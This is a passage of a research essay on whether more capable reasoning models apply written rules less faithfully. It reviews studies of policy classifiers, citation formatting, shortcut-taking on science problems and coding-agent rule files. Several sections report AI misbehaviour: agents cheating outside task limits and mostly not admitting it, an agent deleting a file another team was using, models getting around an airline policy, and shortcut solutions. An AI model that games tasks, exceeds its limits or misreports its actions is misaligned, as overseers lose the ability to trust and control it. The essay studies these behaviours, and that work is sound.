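Claude Opus 4.5 needed several steps of reasoning to get around the airline's policy, but a model may need just as many steps to follow a policy. Suppose a website's policy forbids threats, allows them in fiction, and forbids them again if the fiction names a real person. A model that reasons first can find the relevant rule, check each exception and then decide, whereas a model that answers at once has to do all of this before it writes its first word. If reasoning mostly works like this, newer models should apply written rules better because they reason better, which is the opposite of the effect proposed by the explanation under test.

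### Training a model to remember a policy

In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a training method for its reasoning models that relied on this idea. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the method came from the observation that stronger reasoning models give safer answers when given a written safety policy.

The developers label each prompt with the kind of risk it involves, such as self-harm. They give a reasoning model the prompt together with the part of the policy that covers that risk, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones. They then train the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, but leave out the policy. The reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules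 to reproduce it. In the last stage, the developers reward the model for answers that the grader finds compliant.

Other researchers have used a strong model's reasoning to train a weaker one. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, larger teacher models produced fewer harmful answers when they had the policy, although this could be due to their size as much as their reasoning. The paper attributes unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model, the model as it was beforehand.

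This is good evidence that reasoning can help a model comply with a written policy, but a safety policy is an easy case. A well-trained model would avoid most of what the policy forbids anyway. The model is also trained on the policy, whereas it is first given a researcher's codebook in the prompt.

### A policy supplied at the time of use

The gpt-oss-safeguard models work more like a coder using a codebook. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as reasoning models that read a policy the user writes and classify messages under it. They come in two sizes, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI made them by further training its gpt-oss models, which also reason.

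OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them with the original gpt-oss models, with GPT-5 and with Safety Reasoner, a similar model that the company uses internally. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. The other two tests use older collections of messages and are scored by F1:

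| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because a message counts as correct only if the model is right on every policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get about 47% of the messages entirely right, and one that was right 80% of the time would get about 33%.

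GPT-5 beat gpt-oss-120b by 11 points on this test, which is evidence against the idea that stronger reasoners apply written policies less well. Extra training on policies raised the scores of the gpt-oss models by more than that, 14 points for the larger and 11.5 for the smaller. The table also shows that a small model trained for this work can match a much stronger general one. All six models reason, so we can't tell from their scores what reasoning itself contributes.

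It is less certain how far that training would carry over to an unfamiliar codebook. If the test policies resembled those used in training, the models may have learned OpenAI's usual decisions as well as how to read a policy. On ToxicChat, where OpenAI wrote a short prompt by hand, the training raised F1 by only 2.6 and 4.0 points, though F1 isn't directly comparable with the stricter measure. Swapping the definitions, as Mishra and colleagues did, would help separate the two kinds of learning.

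OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The models are also too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform hosts, so the company uses smaller classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines.

OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. This warning matters more for the explanation under test, because if a label followed from such reasoning, the model would have replaced the written rule with another one. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens or whether it makes the labels less accurate.

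The extra training also made the models worse at obeying some plain instructions. In one test, the developer's message forbade a certain phrase and the user tried to trick the model into writing it. The original gpt-oss-120b avoided the phrase 91% of the time, compared with 79% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. OpenAI has no explanation for this yet. Codebooks rarely have to withstand a hostile user, but the result shows that a model can improve at one kind of rule-following while getting worse at another.

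### One rule among many

More recent work has found that models apply a rule less strictly when it is part of a longer document. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had models judge whether an AI system's response broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then with a set of rules that included it.

In one example, a parent asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The response calls it generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't mention a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice. When it was given OpenAI's full Model Spec, a long document that sets out how the company's models should behave, it wrote "I don't see major violations" and found none under any rule. The word "major" may mean that Haiku had begun to overlook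 small violations, which would mildly reinterpret the task. Haiku may also have given this rule less attention among so many others.

Nearly all the inconsistencies were towards leniency, and they became more common in every model as the set of rules grew. Telling the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, whereas further training and clearer rules did. The stricter judgement could be the wrong one, so an inconsistency doesn't always mean that the more lenient judgement was an error. But a model that applies an exclusion rule well when a researcher tests it on its own may not apply it equally well inside a 40-page codebook.

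### Legal citations under the *Bluebook*

American lawyers format citations according to the *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages. Some of its rules are as arbitrary as the council's exclusion rule appears to be. For example, when "e.g." follows another introductory word such as "see", the comma before it must be in italics but the comma after it must not.

In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) tested six leading models on 914 citations. The prompt gave the model accurate details of a source, for instance that Susette Kelo's case against the City of New London is a 2005 Supreme Court decision in volume 545 of United States Reports, at page 469. The model then had to produce *Kelo v. City of New London*, 545 U.S. 469 (2005). A program compared the answer with the reference character by character, including italics and small capitals, but ignored trivial differences such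 as a final full stop.

The *Bluebook* has one set of conventions for court documents and another for law journals. Dahl and Martínez took the reference answers for court documents from two textbooks and those for journals from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review*. Across both sets, the six models averaged 42.6% without reasoning and without the rules in the prompt. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they studied most closely:

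| Set-up | Court documents | Law journals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules in the prompt, no reasoning | 66.3% | 18.1% | 42.2% |
| No rules in the prompt, medium reasoning | 69.7% | 25.3% | 47.5% |
| Relevant rules in the prompt, no reasoning | 79.2% | 47.1% | 63.1% |
| Model extracts the details, a program applies the rules | 84.0% | 73.8% | 78.9% |

Reasoning added 5.3 points, but more than half of the citations still broke a rule. The model had to rely on its memory of the *Bluebook* in that comparison, so the gain is little evidence of how it reasons over rules it can read. Supplying the rules added 20.9 points. When Dahl and Martínez also switched on reasoning, the further gain was again modest. The economists found a similar pattern with GPT 5.4, where the definitions mattered far more than reasoning did once the model had them.

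The small gain from reasoning came mostly from slightly better compliance with typographical rules. This fits poorly with the explanation being tested, that models replace rules that seem pointless with their own judgement, because typographical rules have the least obvious purpose.

Most of the wrong citations would still have led a reader to the source, but some errors were serious. Models swapped the parties in the name of a case, omitted the author of a student article, and confused one publisher's edition of the New York statutes with another's. A model invented a volume and page number for an unpublished decision. In a Kentucky case from 1909, a model added an abbreviation for the Court of Appeals because that was the court's name. The correct form is "Ky." because the Court of Appeals was the state's highest court until 1976.

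Dahl and Martínez print seven serious errors, and none looks like a deliberate departure from a rule. The models seem to have lacked a fact, forgotten a convention or copied something incorrectly. However, the final citations alone can't rule out that a model reinterpreted a rule, and the models ran without reasoning in the main tests.

Faulty reference answers don't explain the scores either. Dahl and Martínez corrected a few of them while building their own formatting program, then rescored the models against the original answers. No model's score changed by more than about half a point.

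People who practise can do better than reasoning models. Five American law reviews gave a reasoning model (o3 at four, GPT-5 at the other) the citation exam they use to select student editors. At four of the five, the model scored below every student who was selected. It ranked 131st of 291 applicants at one review and last of 119 at another.

The largest improvement came from leaving the rules to an ordinary program. In the last row of the table, GPT-5.6 Sol only identifies the type of source and extracts details such as names and dates, and the program formats the citation. Given correct details, the program correctly formatted every citation in the original test and 98.2% of 228 new ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the six models, rose from 22.7% to 77.0% with this program, above the 51.3% that Claude Opus 5 scored on its own without the rules.

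The council researchers could divide the work in the same way. The model would label whether each letter reports a fault and whether it contains a question, and a few lines of code would apply the exclusion rule. The model couldn't override the rule because it wouldn't be applying it. It could still label a rhetorical question about broken paving as not a question, so the codebook would also need to define what counts as a question.

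### Models in the place of judges

Legal decisions are a harder test because following a rule can produce a result that seems unfair. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

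Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students had behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

Posner described a similar result in an April 2026 lecture. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. The law school doesn't name the models, so it's unclear from this result whether newer models apply the law more strictly than older ones.

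GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, so its strictness isn't evidence about the effect of reasoning. But if the judges' decisions were used as reference labels, GPT-4o would lose points wherever the judges had departed from precedent out of sympathy.

*Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reports an experiment in which Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim compared successive OpenAI models, though on moral dilemmas rather than law. In the best known of these dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one. A utilitarian chooses the outcome that does the least harm overall, while a deontologist asks whether the act itself violates a duty, such as the duty not to kill.

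GPT-3.5 responded to instructions about which principle to apply, but often refused to decide. GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds. The reasoning model o3-mini followed that instruction, but didn't balance the two principles when told to.

The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 looks like the predicted pattern, in which a more capable model puts its own view ahead of a written instruction. But neither model was trained to reason before answering, and o3-mini, which was, followed the instruction again. o3-mini's failure to balance the principles is harder to interpret. The model may have had trouble because the rule was vague, since an instruction to balance two things leaves a lot open unless it says how much each should count.

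### Why reasoning hurt on the puzzles and not here

Reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the altered puzzles by about 30 points but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on legal citations by five. Training on the rules explains some of this difference. Such training clearly helped the gpt-oss models, whereas Fu and colleagues found that training for mathematics and programming made models follow instructions less well. But reasoning slightly helped GPT-5.6 Sol even though it is a general model.

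Complete rules matter too. Reasoning lowered GPT 5.4's score on the voting game only when the prompt left out the codebook. On the *Bluebook* task, it helped even without the rules, though a model can learn many of those rules in training from the citations in court opinions and law journals, whereas GPT 5.4 could only guess at the economists' scale. But completeness can't be the whole explanation, because the puzzle about infertile rabbits stated every condition the model needed.

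The remaining difference is whether a rule conflicts with an answer that seems more sensible. A rule about an italic comma doesn't, because a model has no alternative that seems better. A safety policy mostly doesn't either, since a model would probably flag most of what it forbids without being told. But the rule about infertile rabbits conflicts with the familiar Fibonacci sequence, and the council's exclusion rule conflicts with the obvious label, because it counts an obvious complaint as a REQUEST.

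This explanation fits the contrast best, but none of these studies varied whether the rules defied common sense. gpt-oss-safeguard would suit a test of it, because users can set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Researchers could give it an ordinary policy and then one with a rule that defies common sense, such as treating every message that thanks somebody as a violation. If the explanation is right, accuracy should fall with more reasoning under the odd rule but not under the ordinary policy.

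## Rule-breaking across successive releases

If better reasoning made models less willing to follow rules as written, rule-breaking should usually increase from one release to the next. Checking for that trend requires testing several versions from one model family on the same problems, with the same judge. A single case, such as the airline loopholes that Claude Opus 4.5 found, isn't enough.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared successive releases from three model families on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for shortcuts, where a model gets an answer without doing the reasoning the problem calls for.

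### What counts as a shortcut

The researchers asked three questions to decide whether a solution took a shortcut: whether the suspect step replaced something the problem tests, whether it avoided the necessary reasoning or did that reasoning in another way, and whether the solution established the answer or showed only that the answer fits some of the facts. Using a different method from the reference solution didn't count as a shortcut.

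In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the percentage matched, but it took a shortcut by not calculating the percentages for the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. Another solution, to a similar problem, also tested a candidate but took no shortcut. It first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked every stated fact and used the equation to exclude other metals.

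Ren and colleagues tested language models as judges on 300 solutions labelled by experts with doctorates in the three subjects. A panel of three models agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. It caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds. But with those error rates, the panel would underestimate the rate only if more than about 30% of solutions contained a shortcut, and would overestimate it if fewer did.

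### Two families improve and one reverses

For the comparison of versions, one judge from outside each family assessed all of that family's solutions to the same 289 problems:

| Family | Versions, oldest to newest | Solutions with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

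Because some judges are much stricter than others, the table can't show whether Gemini takes fewer shortcuts than GPT. Within a family, the judge assessed about 260 solutions per version, so gaps of less than six to eight points may be due to chance. The latest improvements in GPT and Gemini are smaller than that, but both families improved convincingly over the whole period and also became more accurate. The rise from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is too large to be due to chance.

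Opus 4.8 also scored lower than Opus 4.7 on a larger set of problems, getting 34.0% right compared with 42.0%. The panel found shortcuts in 38.2% of Opus 4.8's solutions to these problems and 20.9% of Opus 4.7's, but this comparison is unfair to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was on the panel and could not judge its own work, so its solutions counted as shortcuts only if both of the other judges agreed. For Opus 4.8, two votes out of three were enough. The table avoids this problem and still shows the reversal.

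Nearly all the extra shortcuts led to wrong answers. On the larger set, the share of solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut was 8.9% for Opus 4.7 and 8.0% for Opus 4.8, while the share that took a shortcut to a wrong answer rose from 12.0% to 30.2%. This fits a wider pattern among the models Ren and colleagues tested, in which weaker models took shortcuts more often when they couldn't solve a problem properly.

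The reversal fits the explanation under test poorly, because that explanation requires the newer version to reason better, and Opus 4.8 reasoned worse on these problems. Most shortcuts across all the models also involved recalling or guessing a formula or an answer rather than changing what the problem asked. The exceptions include solutions that dropped a stated condition and solved an easier problem, much as other models did with the infertile rabbits. Ren and colleagues put these in a residual category that made up 6.7% of the shortcuts in mathematics, 14.5% in chemistry and 18.7% in physics. They don't report whether such cases became more common in newer versions, and they didn't test what caused Opus 4.8's reversal.

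### Forbidding the shortcuts

None of the models in the table broke a written rule, because their prompt didn't mention shortcuts. In a separate experiment, Ren and colleagues added instructions against shortcuts for GPT-5.2, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The instructions also let the model decline a problem that it couldn't solve rigorously:

| Instruction | Shortcuts | Correct answers | Correct without a shortcut | Declined |
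|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 10.5% | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| State the plan first and mark guesses | 6.9% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The models mostly complied once the prompt contained a rule. This experiment didn't include Opus 4.8, so it is unknown whether that model would have complied as well as Opus 4.7.

Complying with the strictest instruction lowered accuracy by about eight points, mainly because the models declined problems they would otherwise have guessed correctly. A newer version that followed such a rule more faithfully could therefore score lower than an older one that ignored it. The same could happen if the council codebook told coders to leave a letter uncoded unless they could point to the sentence that justified the code. An obedient model would leave the difficult letters blank and miss the points that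 another model would earn by guessing some of them correctly.

### Project rules for programming agents

Programming agents, which write and edit software for a user, usually start a session by reading a file of the project's rules. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested one such rule in 1,650 sessions with Claude models. The rule required agents to begin every function (a named block of code) they wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The file said that an internal audit system required this. Without the file, the agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions.

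With the same file and settings, Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in 67.7% of its functions and Opus 4.6 in 54.9%, although Opus was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. McMillan warns against concluding that more capable models follow rules less well, because he could compare only two models under matched conditions and couldn't separate capability from differences in how Anthropic had trained them to follow instructions. He also used one simple marker, one set of tasks and one project for this comparison, and the order might reverse on others.

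The gap is also less certain than it looks. McMillan's significance test treated every function as a separate observation, but each model produced its functions in only about 50 sessions, and functions from the same session tend to resemble one another. Elsewhere in the study, a gap of nearly eight points between rule files of different lengths came fairly close to significance when he compared individual functions, but he found no sign of a difference when he compared whole sessions.

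Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 belong to the same generation, so the gap between them isn't a regression between releases. The next version of Opus, Opus 4.7, did better, with 82.0% compliance. But it needed a newer version of the agent software, which switched on extended thinking by default. It also wrote no code in 11 of its 50 sessions, which McMillan's figure excludes. The improvement could come from the model, the software, extended thinking or the excluded sessions.

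The omissions look more like forgetting the rule than deciding to ignore it. In the main set of sessions, all with Sonnet 4.6, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. In sessions with an omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. The agent still included the comment 55% of the time after that, which would be strange if it had decided the rule was pointless. A second file that forbade comments inside functions made no measurable difference, with 64.1% compliance when the rules conflicted and 63.7% when they did not.

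### Old rules and newer models

Users often add a rule after an agent makes a mistake, and a later model may no longer need it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested this on files he used for job applications, language study and personal deadlines. He restored the files to their state before each of five past failures and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times with the fix and three times without it.

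Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks, and on three of those the old failure never occurred, with or without the fix. Only one of these three tests removed a written rule, which told the agent to check the newest log entry before quoting an earlier decision. Sonnet 5.5 did so without being told. Another test kept a written ban on long dashes and changed only an automatic check for them. In the third, the agent never attempted the dangerous command that the fix would have blocked.

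Three runs are also very few, since a failure that happens one time in three would not appear in any of them about 30% of the time. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi adds that the original failures involved other models and that his reconstructed prompts may have left out whatever triggered them.

The unfinished task shows more about how successive versions differ. It was meant to test a rule about estimating how long a job would take, but another rule required the agent to stop and ask before doing non-essential work when a deadline was near. The deadlines in the restored files looked close because the agent read the current date from the computer's clock. Sonnet 4.5 did the task in all six runs, while Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 declined it in all six of theirs. A scoring program that checked for a finished job would score the newer models lower, even though they followed a written rule that the older one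 did not.

### Judging research proposals

A capable model can also do badly on a fixed task that has no codebook. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 fixed pairs. The reference labels were the preferences of experienced researchers, who discussed disagreements before settling their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels the researchers felt strongly about, and estimated that people would match 77% of them. Claude Fable 5 matched 60%.

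That score amounts to about 55 of only 92 pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Random guessing would give a result at least that far from half about 8% of the time.

A low score on TASTE also doesn't show that a model broke a rule, because its reference labels come from researchers' preferences, not from applying a codebook. A model could disagree with the researchers because it judges research badly or gives weight to different qualities in a proposal. The scores can't distinguish between these causes or show whether better reasoning played any part.

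### Cheating by agents

Other testers have measured how often agents break the rules of a task to complete it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models that had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems. The institute counted it as cheating if a model went outside the task's limits, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that wasn't a target. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated at least once and most did not admit it when asked.

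The rate of attempted cheating shows no steady trend across OpenAI's releases. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to the Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). These small differences may be due to chance. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, shows a much wider spread between current models. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one of them, described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. These are some of the rates, from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI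 та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models released within months of one another therefore behave very differently, and some of the most capable ones cheat least. This is evidence against the idea that stronger reasoning generally makes models break rules. The table compares different families, so it doesn't show that rule-breaking is falling. Even the two Gemini models don't allow a direct comparison between versions, because Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line.

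A model's developer is also a poor predictor of how the model will behave across different tests. On the science problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro got a smaller share of its correct answers through shortcuts than any of the other ten models. On Gray Swan's scenarios, a different Gemini model had the highest rate of cheating in the table. Neither result would predict how well a Gemini model applies a codebook.

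### Separating reasoning from the rest of a release

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how well other models supported people in distress, using nine scales from 1 to 10. On the scale for holding back advice when the person only wanted someone to listen, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1. No other version change among the 26 they examined produced a drop of even half a point. The average over all nine scales fell by only 0.32, which almost hid the change. They then tested two possible causes of the large drop.

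Huang and colleagues then told GPT-5 to reflect the person's feelings and to give advice only when asked. Its score rose by 3.46 points, passing GPT-4.1's usual score, although the gain was only about half as large with two other judges. As with the shortcuts, a new release had changed the model's default behavior, and a written instruction largely reversed the change.

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models with reasoning switched on and off. None got significantly worse with reasoning on, and three improved. The average change was +0.17 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning had seemed a likely cause of lower scores because three models built for it had each scored about two to three points below another model from the same developer, but those gaps must have come mostly from something else.

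A comparison of two releases measures the combined effect of everything the developer changed, including training data, the behaviour it rewarded and default settings. Ren and colleagues didn't vary reasoning within Opus 4.8, so a change in how the model reasons is only one possible cause of its extra shortcuts.
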